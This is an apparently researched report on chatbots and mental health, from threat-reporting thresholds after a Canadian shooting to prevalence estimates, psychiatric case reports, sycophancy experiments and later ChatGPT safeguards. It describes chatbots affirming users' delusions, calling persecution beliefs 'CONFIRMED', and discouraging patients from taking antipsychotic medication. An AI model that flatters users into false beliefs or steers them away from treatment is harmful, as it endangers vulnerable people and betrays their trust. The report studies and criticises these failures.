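Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February, two weeks after the shooting. In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on when the automatic system raises a flag.

The most important change was that reviewers no longer had to see a target, a means and a time in the conversation before judging that violence might be imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts would help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

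According to the letter, OpenAI had begun consulting experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least part of this work came before the shooting. The letter does not date each change, so it is unclear whether the looser criteria were also in force by then. If they were, reviewing banned accounts again might have led OpenAI to Van Rootselaar in time.

Solomon complained that the promises came without a detailed plan, Global News reported. In March he asked Sam Altman to apply the new criteria to past cases, and Altman agreed, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. OpenAI would report any missed cases to the RCMP. By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to the company's protocols and was preparing a report on them (rdnewsNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

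Altman apologised to the town that month for not alerting the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Fortune (2026). He wanted a national threshold for when AI companies must make a report. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have protocols for crises involving self-harm or violence. The province objected that the bill did not require companies to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

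### Where to set the threshold

The argument for a low threshold is that an unnecessary referral may take up a few hours of police time and frighten the person they visit, while a missed one may lead to deaths. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology and public-interest law clinic, also points out that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no public accountability when they are wrong.

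But attackers are so rare among hundreds of millions of users that even an accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

False alarms can also do serious harm. Police might visit someone who had written a violent story or confessed to an angry thought, and police visits to people in crisis sometimes end in death. In April 2025 police shot and killed a 35-year-old American man with schizophrenia, who believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he had been talking to through ChatGPT.

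CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* warns that a company works from fragments of language, without knowing the user's real circumstances. This is a reason to distrust the company's judgement, but not clearly a reason to avoid telling the police. Police can find out whether someone owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour, and a vague message may mean much more to an officer who knows these things.

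The privacy objection is stronger for chatbots than for social media because, as The Logic notes, people tell chatbots things they would never post. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer users who threatened others to the police but, for privacy reasons, would not refer users at risk of self-harm. People in distress may also stop confiding in chatbots if they think they could be reported. Someone like Jaswant Singh Chail, who had lied to almost everyone except his chatbot, could lose the one place where he speaks honestly. But Chail's case also shows that confiding in a chatbot doesn't protect anyone if the chatbot just approves of a violent plan.

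There is little direct evidence on whether users would go silent. According to OpenAI, after a series of cautious replies in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI cited this to dispute a claim that its updates had made violent content easier to get. Her case is also weak evidence that a dangerous user who meets resistance may switch to another service, where the first company can no longer see them.

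By the time staff debated whether to call the police in June 2025, software and reviewers had already narrowed hundreds of millions of users down to one account that worried several of them. This makes the number of users less relevant to the decision. OpenAI could have referred this account to the police without reporting every violent message, so the case for a referral was strong. The company now accepts that its criteria should have led to one.

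The choice still looks easier in hindsight than it was. If reviewers saw hundreds of similar accounts that month and none of the other users hurt anyone, Van Rootselaar's may not have stood out. To judge OpenAI's threshold for warning the police, outsiders would need to know how many users it refers for threats of violence, how many it considers but rejects, and how many in each group prove dangerous. OpenAI already publishes the number of reports it makes about child exploitation. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026.

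### The therapist's duty to warn

Therapists have faced this conflict between confidentiality and safety for decades. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Some US states now impose a similar duty, while others only permit therapists to break confidentiality.

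OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it does not have a therapist's "special duty to warn", which applies when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The roles do differ, because a therapist accepts each patient, knows their history and can ask what they meant, while OpenAI's reviewers have never met the user and see the conversation only after software has flagged it.

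In other ways OpenAI was better placed than a therapist. It had an exact written record that several people could discuss. Its chatbot had also been answering her while she described violence and, according to the judge's summary, said she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

Even a therapist's duty might not have covered Van Rootselaar's messages of June 2025, since it concerns identifiable people and OpenAI's account suggests that the messages named no victim. Soelberg's delusions concerned an identifiable person, but the duty would have applied only if he had threatened her. Telling the police may also not be enough. In the Tarasoff case, the campus police knew of the danger and released the man.

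Laidlaw thinks any legal duty for AI companies to report users should be narrow, to protect privacy, but should apply when there is deep concern about safety, paNOW reported. One way to do this would be to apply the duty only after human reviewers had judged a threat serious. Such a rule could have covered the debate over Van Rootselaar without requiring a report on everyone who asks about past shootings. But it would also give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, because they could not be liable for threats that nobody had read. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum level of monitoring, but staff would then have to read more private conversations.

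## October 2025 to 2026: how common the harm is and whether chatbots cause it

On 27 October 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using it. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations. Mania is a state of extreme energy and elation in which people sleep little and may have delusions.

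More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Adding the three figures would count some people more than once, because one person can show signs of several problems. Multiplying them by 52 would not give yearly totals, because many people probably show the same signs week after week.

The figures count signs of distress, not harm done by the chatbot. A user who describes a suicide plan and takes ChatGPT's advice to call a friend counts the same as one whom ChatGPT encourages to go through with it. Someone who had schizophrenia for 20 years before chatbots existed also counts. OpenAI pointed out that such symptoms occur in every society, so some users of a product this widely used will inevitably have them.

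The estimates can also miss people. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say the least.

### Finding a rare condition among millions of users

OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. An example with an invented detector shows why. Suppose that 0.07% of users are truly affected, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results would be:

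| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |
| Users the detector flags | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, or about 39%, are affected. The detector wrongly flags only one healthy user in a thousand, but there are so many healthy users that they make up most of those flagged. Counting every flagged user as affected would put the share of affected users at 0.16%, more than twice the true figure.

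If the detector made a tenth as many false alarms, the proportion of correct flags would rise to 86%. Finding all 700 affected users would barely help, raising the proportion only to 41%.

In its post, OpenAI does not give its detector's error rates or say whether it corrected its estimates for false alarms. If 0.07% is the share of users flagged, and 0.03% of healthy users set off a false alarm, the true share would be about 0.04%. Missed cases would raise the true figure. The estimate is therefore best read as a rough indication of scale. If a later report gave 0.05%, the drop might reflect a different detector rather than healthier users.

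### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Counts of deaths are also hard to interpret, because some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. The age-adjusted rate was 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If 800 million ChatGPT users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 71,000 deaths a year, or nearly 1,400 a week.

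This calculation is rough because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. Few are small children, for example, and suicide rates differ between countries. But coincidence would still matter unless the true number were far smaller. Many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot in their last weeks, and some will have told it how they felt. Even a long list of these deaths does not show that chatbots raise the risk of suicide without a comparison to the number expected anyway.

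The same figures show that a warning sign is weak evidence about any one person. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide. At 20 attempts per death, ChatGPT's users would make about 27,000 attempts in an average week. OpenAI's estimate of explicit suicidal planning or intent amounts to 1.2 million users, so the great majority of them would not attempt suicide that week.

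National statistics are also not precise enough to reveal a modest effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 700 more or fewer people would die each year. The global rate fell by about the same proportion between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000, before ChatGPT existed.

Coincidence can explain why someone who died had been using ChatGPT, but not what ChatGPT wrote to Zane Shamblin on his last night. The calculation therefore affects only what people can infer from the number of deaths, and the logs remain good evidence of how chatbots behaved.

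### What Anthropic found in Claude's conversations

Anthropic tried to measure something closer to harm, which it called disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really theirs, or acting against their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using language models to rate and summarise them without exposing users' messages.

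The researchers measured the potential for harm separately from signs that it had occurred. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, users believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". The researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100.

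The researchers looked for actual harm in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so the smaller group is not simply part of the larger one. Dividing one figure by the other gives 63%, but this is not the share of severe cases that ended in harm. The 0.076% in the severe category also includes conversations in which Claude invented information, as well as those involving delusions.

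In another 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma, McCain and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound, because someone who follows bad advice may never return to say so. That is reasonable, but false alarms could inflate a figure this small. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with a human's, more than 95% were within one level of each other. The scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a moderate case rated as severe would still have counted as agreement.

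In the study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and both potential and actual harm were more common when users were more vulnerable. Claude usually distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them rather than by making things up. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. The same conflict between users' approval and their interests spoiled OpenAI's update in April 2025.

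### What psychiatrists have written down

Psychiatric records provide evidence independent of the chatbot companies. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 patients' records in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and similar terms. The researchers found signs in 38 patients' notes that chatbot use had harmed their mental health. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions. Six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

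Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the professor who leads the group, thinks the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. He is probably right that the search missed many cases, though nobody knows how many. He also acknowledges that such notes became more common partly because staff were more aware of the issue, and the researchers stress that their study does not prove cause. Østergaard had a hypothesis to support. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, he had suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had therefore described the risk in print before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

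A larger American review followed in October 2026. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee since December 2022. It found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. According to the notes, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

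The 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened amount to 0.013% of everyone in the review. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the figures have very different denominators:

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | Claude conversations in one week | 0.048% |
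| Aarhus University | Notes suggesting harm to mental health of any kind | Psychiatric patients over nearly three years | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Notes of psychosis that chatbot use had worsened | Mental health patients over more than three years | 0.013% |

OpenAI and the Danish researchers both arrived at 0.07%, but this is a coincidence, since OpenAI's figure covers all users in a week and the Danish one covers psychiatric patients over several years. The two reviews of patients' records are easier to compare. The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.02% of the total, so each review found one or two such patients in every 10,000. Both are probably undercounts, because a case enters the data only if a patient mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down.

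Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks, because more than half of the period they searched came after that release. During those two years, chatbots also gained hundreds of millions of users and doctors began to hear about "AI psychosis".

### Individual patients and their other troubles

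Doctors' case reports cover far fewer people, but they show the order in which things happened. The most detailed, from London, is *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). It describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party or similar event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

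The man gave his doctors the transcript. ChatGPT offered some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him he was not broken but expanding. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed, and he refused it, citing a chatbot's advice. The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT".

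Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode. The man had also lost a lot of sleep and was under strain from work, gambling debts and a bereavement. The evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment is stronger, because the transcript contains its advice and he cited it as a reason for refusing the medicine. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor or another health professional.

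*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in Montreal whose illness clearly began before the worst of his chatbot use. He believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks after starting an antipsychotic, he had hardly improved and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

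His doctors replaced the daily tablets with a monthly injection, helped him cut back on the chatbot and moved him into a support group. His delusions weakened over about three months. Because the three changes happened together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from using the chatbot less. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas add that he might have skipped doses anyway, because many people with psychosis do not believe they are ill.

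Two more reported cases have a similar mixture of causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises an American case in which a 26-year-old woman believed she could communicate with her dead brother.

| Patient | What the chatbot did | Other possible causes | Source |
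|---|---|---|---|
| Man in his thirties, London | Affirmed a spiritual awakening and discouraged medication | Several drugs, almost no sleep, debt, bereavement | Shah and Morrin |
| Man of 19, Montreal | Encouraged him to skip his medication | Existing psychosis, little awareness of being ill | Palaniyappan and Krishnadas |
| Girl of 13, London | Suggested that she had supernatural powers | Mood disorder in the family, earlier depression, a probable virus, caffeine, no sleep | Aquilina |
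| Woman of 26, United States | Encouraged her belief and told her she was not crazy | Lost sleep, prescription stimulants | Olisaeloka and colleagues |

Three of the four cases involved lost sleep, which makes the cause harder to determine. Sleeplessness can help bring on mania, and mania also keeps people awake. The girl in London recalled staying up at night for five hours talking to the chatbot. If the conversations kept her awake, the lost sleep was partly a way the chatbot affected her rather than a separate cause.

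The case with the fewest competing explanations comes from Denmark. A student in his twenties, who did not use drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over eight weeks of intense use, he became manic. He believed that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs. He has since recovered and works full-time. His psychiatrists, who have read the chat log, agree with him that he would not have fallen ill without the chatbot. However, he was also under heavy strain at the time, because both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, another relative was dying, and he had a thesis to finish.

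In hospital, the student mentioned that some of his ideas came from ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up. His psychiatrists realised this was important only about six months after he went home, once he had told his story to a journalist. A search of hospital notes might therefore have missed one of the clearest cases on record.

### Experiments on users

In a randomised experiment, people are assigned to groups by chance, so a difference between the groups is good evidence of cause. No experiment has tested whether chatbots bring on psychosis or suicide, and it would be unethical to try to produce either. Researchers have run experiments on milder effects.

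*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that some OpenAI staff had thought too small to act on. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

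These differences had small effects. For the same amount of use, people who used voice ended 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

The trial's best-known result is that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison was not randomized. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about someone like Bowen Wan, who sent more than 1,000 messages a week.

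The strongest evidence that a chatbot's agreement changes people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

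The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it in an eight-round chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The other two used invented disputes and a single written reply.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
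|---|---|---|
| Invented dispute, with a warm or neutral style of reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Invented dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received sycophantic answers with people who received non-sycophantic ones. In the live chat, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label weakened the effect. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again.

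*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, suggests how this might work. The sycophantic model was much less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Similarly, in the worst of the long conversations, the chatbot helped to shut out relatives who disagreed.

But the experiments measured participants' intentions shortly after the answer and did not check whether they later apologised. The researchers chose minor conflicts to avoid upsetting people. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may have arisen because the more critical model made people doubt themselves. That would still be an effect of the chatbot's answers, though perhaps a welcome one. The study shows that flattery can shift an ordinary person's judgement in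 a single sitting, but does not show that months of it can produce a delusion.

Chatbots can also relieve symptoms. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot whose answers all came from generative AI. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, people who used Therabot had significantly fewer depressive symptoms than people on a waiting list, and felt a bond with it similar to the one patients feel with a human therapist.

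A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who join a trial and receive nothing may be disappointed, while regular attention of any kind can lift someone's mood. Østergaard has said that he is "not impressed" by the trials of therapy chatbots so far. The result also applies to a product that researchers built for therapy, not to general assistants. The National Eating Disorders Association's Tessa had also done well in a trial, but it gave harmful advice after its operator changed how it produced answers. Still, the Therabot result is evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot is harmful in itself, and the chatbot's replies seem to matter more.

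### Three views of the cause

People who accept all this evidence still disagree about what would have happened to the patients without a chatbot. Some think a chatbot can make a healthy person ill, others think it worsens an existing vulnerability, and others think it mostly records an illness that would have developed anyway.

The Danish student's case is the best evidence that a chatbot can make a healthy person ill. At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues judged that three of the 28 patients had been healthy before a chatbot set off new symptoms. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Cheng and colleagues also found in experiments that sycophancy can change the beliefs of people who are not unwell.

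Each of these points has a weakness. Psychosis often begins in young adulthood, and young adults are also keen users of chatbots. Doctors may ask more about a patient's recent habits when the illness is new. Most of the Vanderbilt patients had some psychiatric history, since 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. And becoming surer that you were right in a quarrel is very different from believing that you lead a resistance movement.

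There is more evidence that chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability. Bergson and colleagues placed 18 of the 28 patients in this category. In Anthropic's data, vulnerable users were more likely to come away with a distorted belief. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a possible path in which someone starts using a chatbot for ordinary tasks, learns to trust it, and turns to it with personal matters when lonely or under stress. A delusional spiral can then begin, and as the user withdraws from other people, they are left talking mainly to the chatbot. The route was simpler in Montreal, where the patient was already ill. A chatbot that tells an ill person to stop taking an effective medicine can do harm without creating any delusion.

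However, the Vanderbilt categories depend on researchers' judgement of other clinicians' notes, and nobody has validated them clinically. Vulnerability also makes it harder to distinguish between making a healthy person ill and making a vulnerable person worse. The 13-year-old in London had a family history of mood disorder, but many people with such a history never fall ill. If she would have stayed well without the chatbot, it caused her illness even though she was already vulnerable.

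The third view is that psychosis leads a person who is becoming ill to talk to a chatbot for hours, leaving a striking transcript. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who believe chatbots contribute to delusions, call it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads people to use them intensively. The best evidence for this view is the 28 patients at Vanderbilt who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. These cases suggest that delusions incorporate whatever technology people are talking about, so a chatbot's presence at the centre of a delusion does not show that it caused the delusion. The suicide calculation also supports caution about inferring cause.

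The view that chatbots merely record illness can explain why ill people use them so much, and probably many of the cases that reach the newspapers, but it cannot easily explain why patients refuse medicine. A diary would have preserved the London patient's grand ideas, but it would not have advised him against olanzapine, as the chatbot did. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots either cause or worsen psychosis. It is right that neither has been proven, but there is fairly good evidence that chatbots have made some ill people harder to treat, and much weaker evidence that they have made healthy people ill.

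### A study that could tell them apart

Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases as they arise, and that consenting patients donate their transcripts, which researchers would link to their health records. Dated messages would show whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms, and the health records would show admissions, medication changes and self-harm. The team also suggests supervised experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is. After each conversation, researchers would measure how certain participants feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how much they want to keep chatting and how they sleep that night.

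To settle the question of cause, researchers would have to combine the two ideas. They could assign consenting users at random to a developer's ordinary model or to one that disagrees more readily, then follow both groups' health for a year or more. Each view predicts a different result:

| View | People with no known risk | People with a past illness or a family history |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots can make healthy people ill | More first episodes with the more agreeable model | More episodes with the more agreeable model |
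| Chatbots worsen existing vulnerability | No difference | More, longer or more severe episodes with the more agreeable model |
| Chatbots mostly record illness | No difference | No difference |

Such a trial would have to be very large, because serious illness is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in 100,000 users of the less agreeable model had a first psychotic episode in a year. If the more agreeable model doubled that number, a trial would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it raised the number by a tenth, the trial would need about 5.5 million in each group.

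No hospital could recruit that many people, but OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and already gives some of them different versions of a model in A/B tests. OpenAI would need users' informed consent to link the results to their medical records, and doctors would have to stop the trial if one group fared clearly worse. People who agree to take part might also be healthier, or warier of chatbots, than those who don't.

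A cheaper study could use changes that developers make anyway. If a company introduced a less sycophantic model in some countries a few months before others, researchers could compare psychiatric admissions between the two groups of countries during those months, without assigning anyone to a model. They could detect only a large effect, because most people admitted to hospital would not be heavy chatbot users and other things would also be changing in those countries.

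## Late 2025 to 2026: new safeguards and how they did in later tests

After the deaths of 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's main model, gave parents some control over their children's accounts and eventually withdrew GPT-4o. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations with its characters. Later tests suggest that newer models handle an obvious crisis much better than GPT-4o did. Progress has been less consistent in long conversations and when a user presents a dangerous subject as fiction.

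### Changes to ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on a ChatGPT update released on 3 October 2025. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated different models' answers. The company also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad answers to users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It used them to train the model and to grade it.

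In an example OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. In the new answer, ChatGPT says that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges the user's fear, suggests a way to calm down and asks whether they could talk to a doctor or a friend. ChatGPT had earlier told Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had similar fears about his mother, that he was not insane.

Some paying users still preferred GPT-4o, so retraining a different model did not help them. In September 2025 OpenAI began using a router, software that checks each message and can pass it to a different model. If a message to GPT-4o suggested acute distress, the router sent it to a model that OpenAI considered safer. Some users were angry when they noticed, because ChatGPT didn't tell them which model had answered unless they asked.

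Routing works only if the software detects the danger. Bowen Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o guided her off her epilepsy drug in January 2026, months after OpenAI began routing messages. The software may not detect distress in a calm question about lowering a dose.

ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions in August 2025, five months after OpenAI's own researchers proposed the idea. Users can dismiss the reminders. OpenAI's October post gives no separate result for them, so it is unclear whether they shorten conversations.

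In August 2025, OpenAI said it was still researching how to deal with warning signs spread over several chats. By September 2026, according to the company, it had a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from different conversations.

### Parental controls and age limits

OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory and voice. Parents cannot normally read the conversations, but OpenAI alerts them if its software detects signs of acute distress and human reviewers also see them.

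Such an alert might have helped Adam Raine's parents, who did not know what he was telling ChatGPT. But a teenager can refuse to link accounts or secretly open another.

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which is meant to protect teenagers whose parents have not set up parental controls. Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the age they gave, how long they have had the account and when they use it. ChatGPT applies stricter rules, which exclude romantic role play, to users classified as probably under 18. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by sending a selfie or identity document to an outside company.

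Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats to two hours a day, lowering the limit as the date approached. They could still use its characters in other ways, such as making stories. The company removed the kind of conversation Sewell Setzer had been having instead of trying to make it safe for children. It introduced age checks at the same time, since the ban depends on knowing who is a minor.

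### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and dropped the older models without notice. Users protested online, many under the slogan "#keep4o". Some relied on GPT-4o for writing or other work, while others regarded it as a friend or partner and found its replacement cold. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, although it had acknowledged that month that the model sometimes failed to recognise delusion and emotional dependency.

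On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Some who thought of the model as a partner were upset that it would disappear the day before Valentine's Day. Users again protested and signed petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

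The protests are good evidence that people valued GPT-4o, but not that it was good for them. Many of the protesters may have lost a source of comfort that had done them no harm. But strong attachment to a chatbot was one of the problems OpenAI was trying to reduce. The company kept the model for six more months, which spared these users a sudden loss but also let them keep using a model it knew had faults.

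### OpenAI's scores for GPT-5

OpenAI tested the October 2025 update on three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. An automated grader judged whether the answers followed the company's guides. The table compares the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5.

| Subject | August version | October version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% |
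| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 94% |

Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones, and found a smaller improvement. The update gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on severe symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These figures use GPT-4o as the baseline and the other set uses the August GPT-5, but the difference between 89% and 39% is wide enough to need explaining.

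Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI built these tests around its existing models' failures, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges. It built its later tests for GPT-6 Astra the same way. Such tests tend to favour any new model, because one with just as many weaknesses in different places would still score higher than the old one.

OpenAI also used the same guides for training and grading, so a high score mainly shows that the model had learned to follow them. Clinicians may want something else, and they agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore does not mean that almost every answer would satisfy a given psychiatrist.

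The clinicians' comparison is also limited because OpenAI reported how much the undesired answers fell, but not how common they were to begin with. A fall of about half could be from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%.

OpenAI also tested its latest models on long conversations that it had selected because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that the latest models remained reliable more than 95% of the time. Two months earlier, it had warned that safety training could degrade in long conversations.

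These test scores are not failure rates in ordinary use, because most real conversations are easier than those in the test. A score of 92% on severe symptoms therefore does not mean that ChatGPT fails 8% of the people who show them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sensitive conversation in 100 is as hard as those in the test, and that the model fails in 0.3% of the others both before and after the update. If it fails in 8% of the hard ones after the update, it fails in about 0.4% of all sensitive conversations.

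| | Hard conversations (1%) | Other conversations (99%) | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before the update | 73% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Failures after the update | 8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The overall failure rate is much lower than the rate on the test. It also improves less, by 63% compared with 89% on the test, because nothing has changed in the easier conversations. OpenAI's estimates for real use show a similar pattern. Failures fell by an estimated 65% for severe symptoms and about 80% for emotional reliance, both less than on the tests. The estimate for suicide was also 65%, slightly more than on the test.

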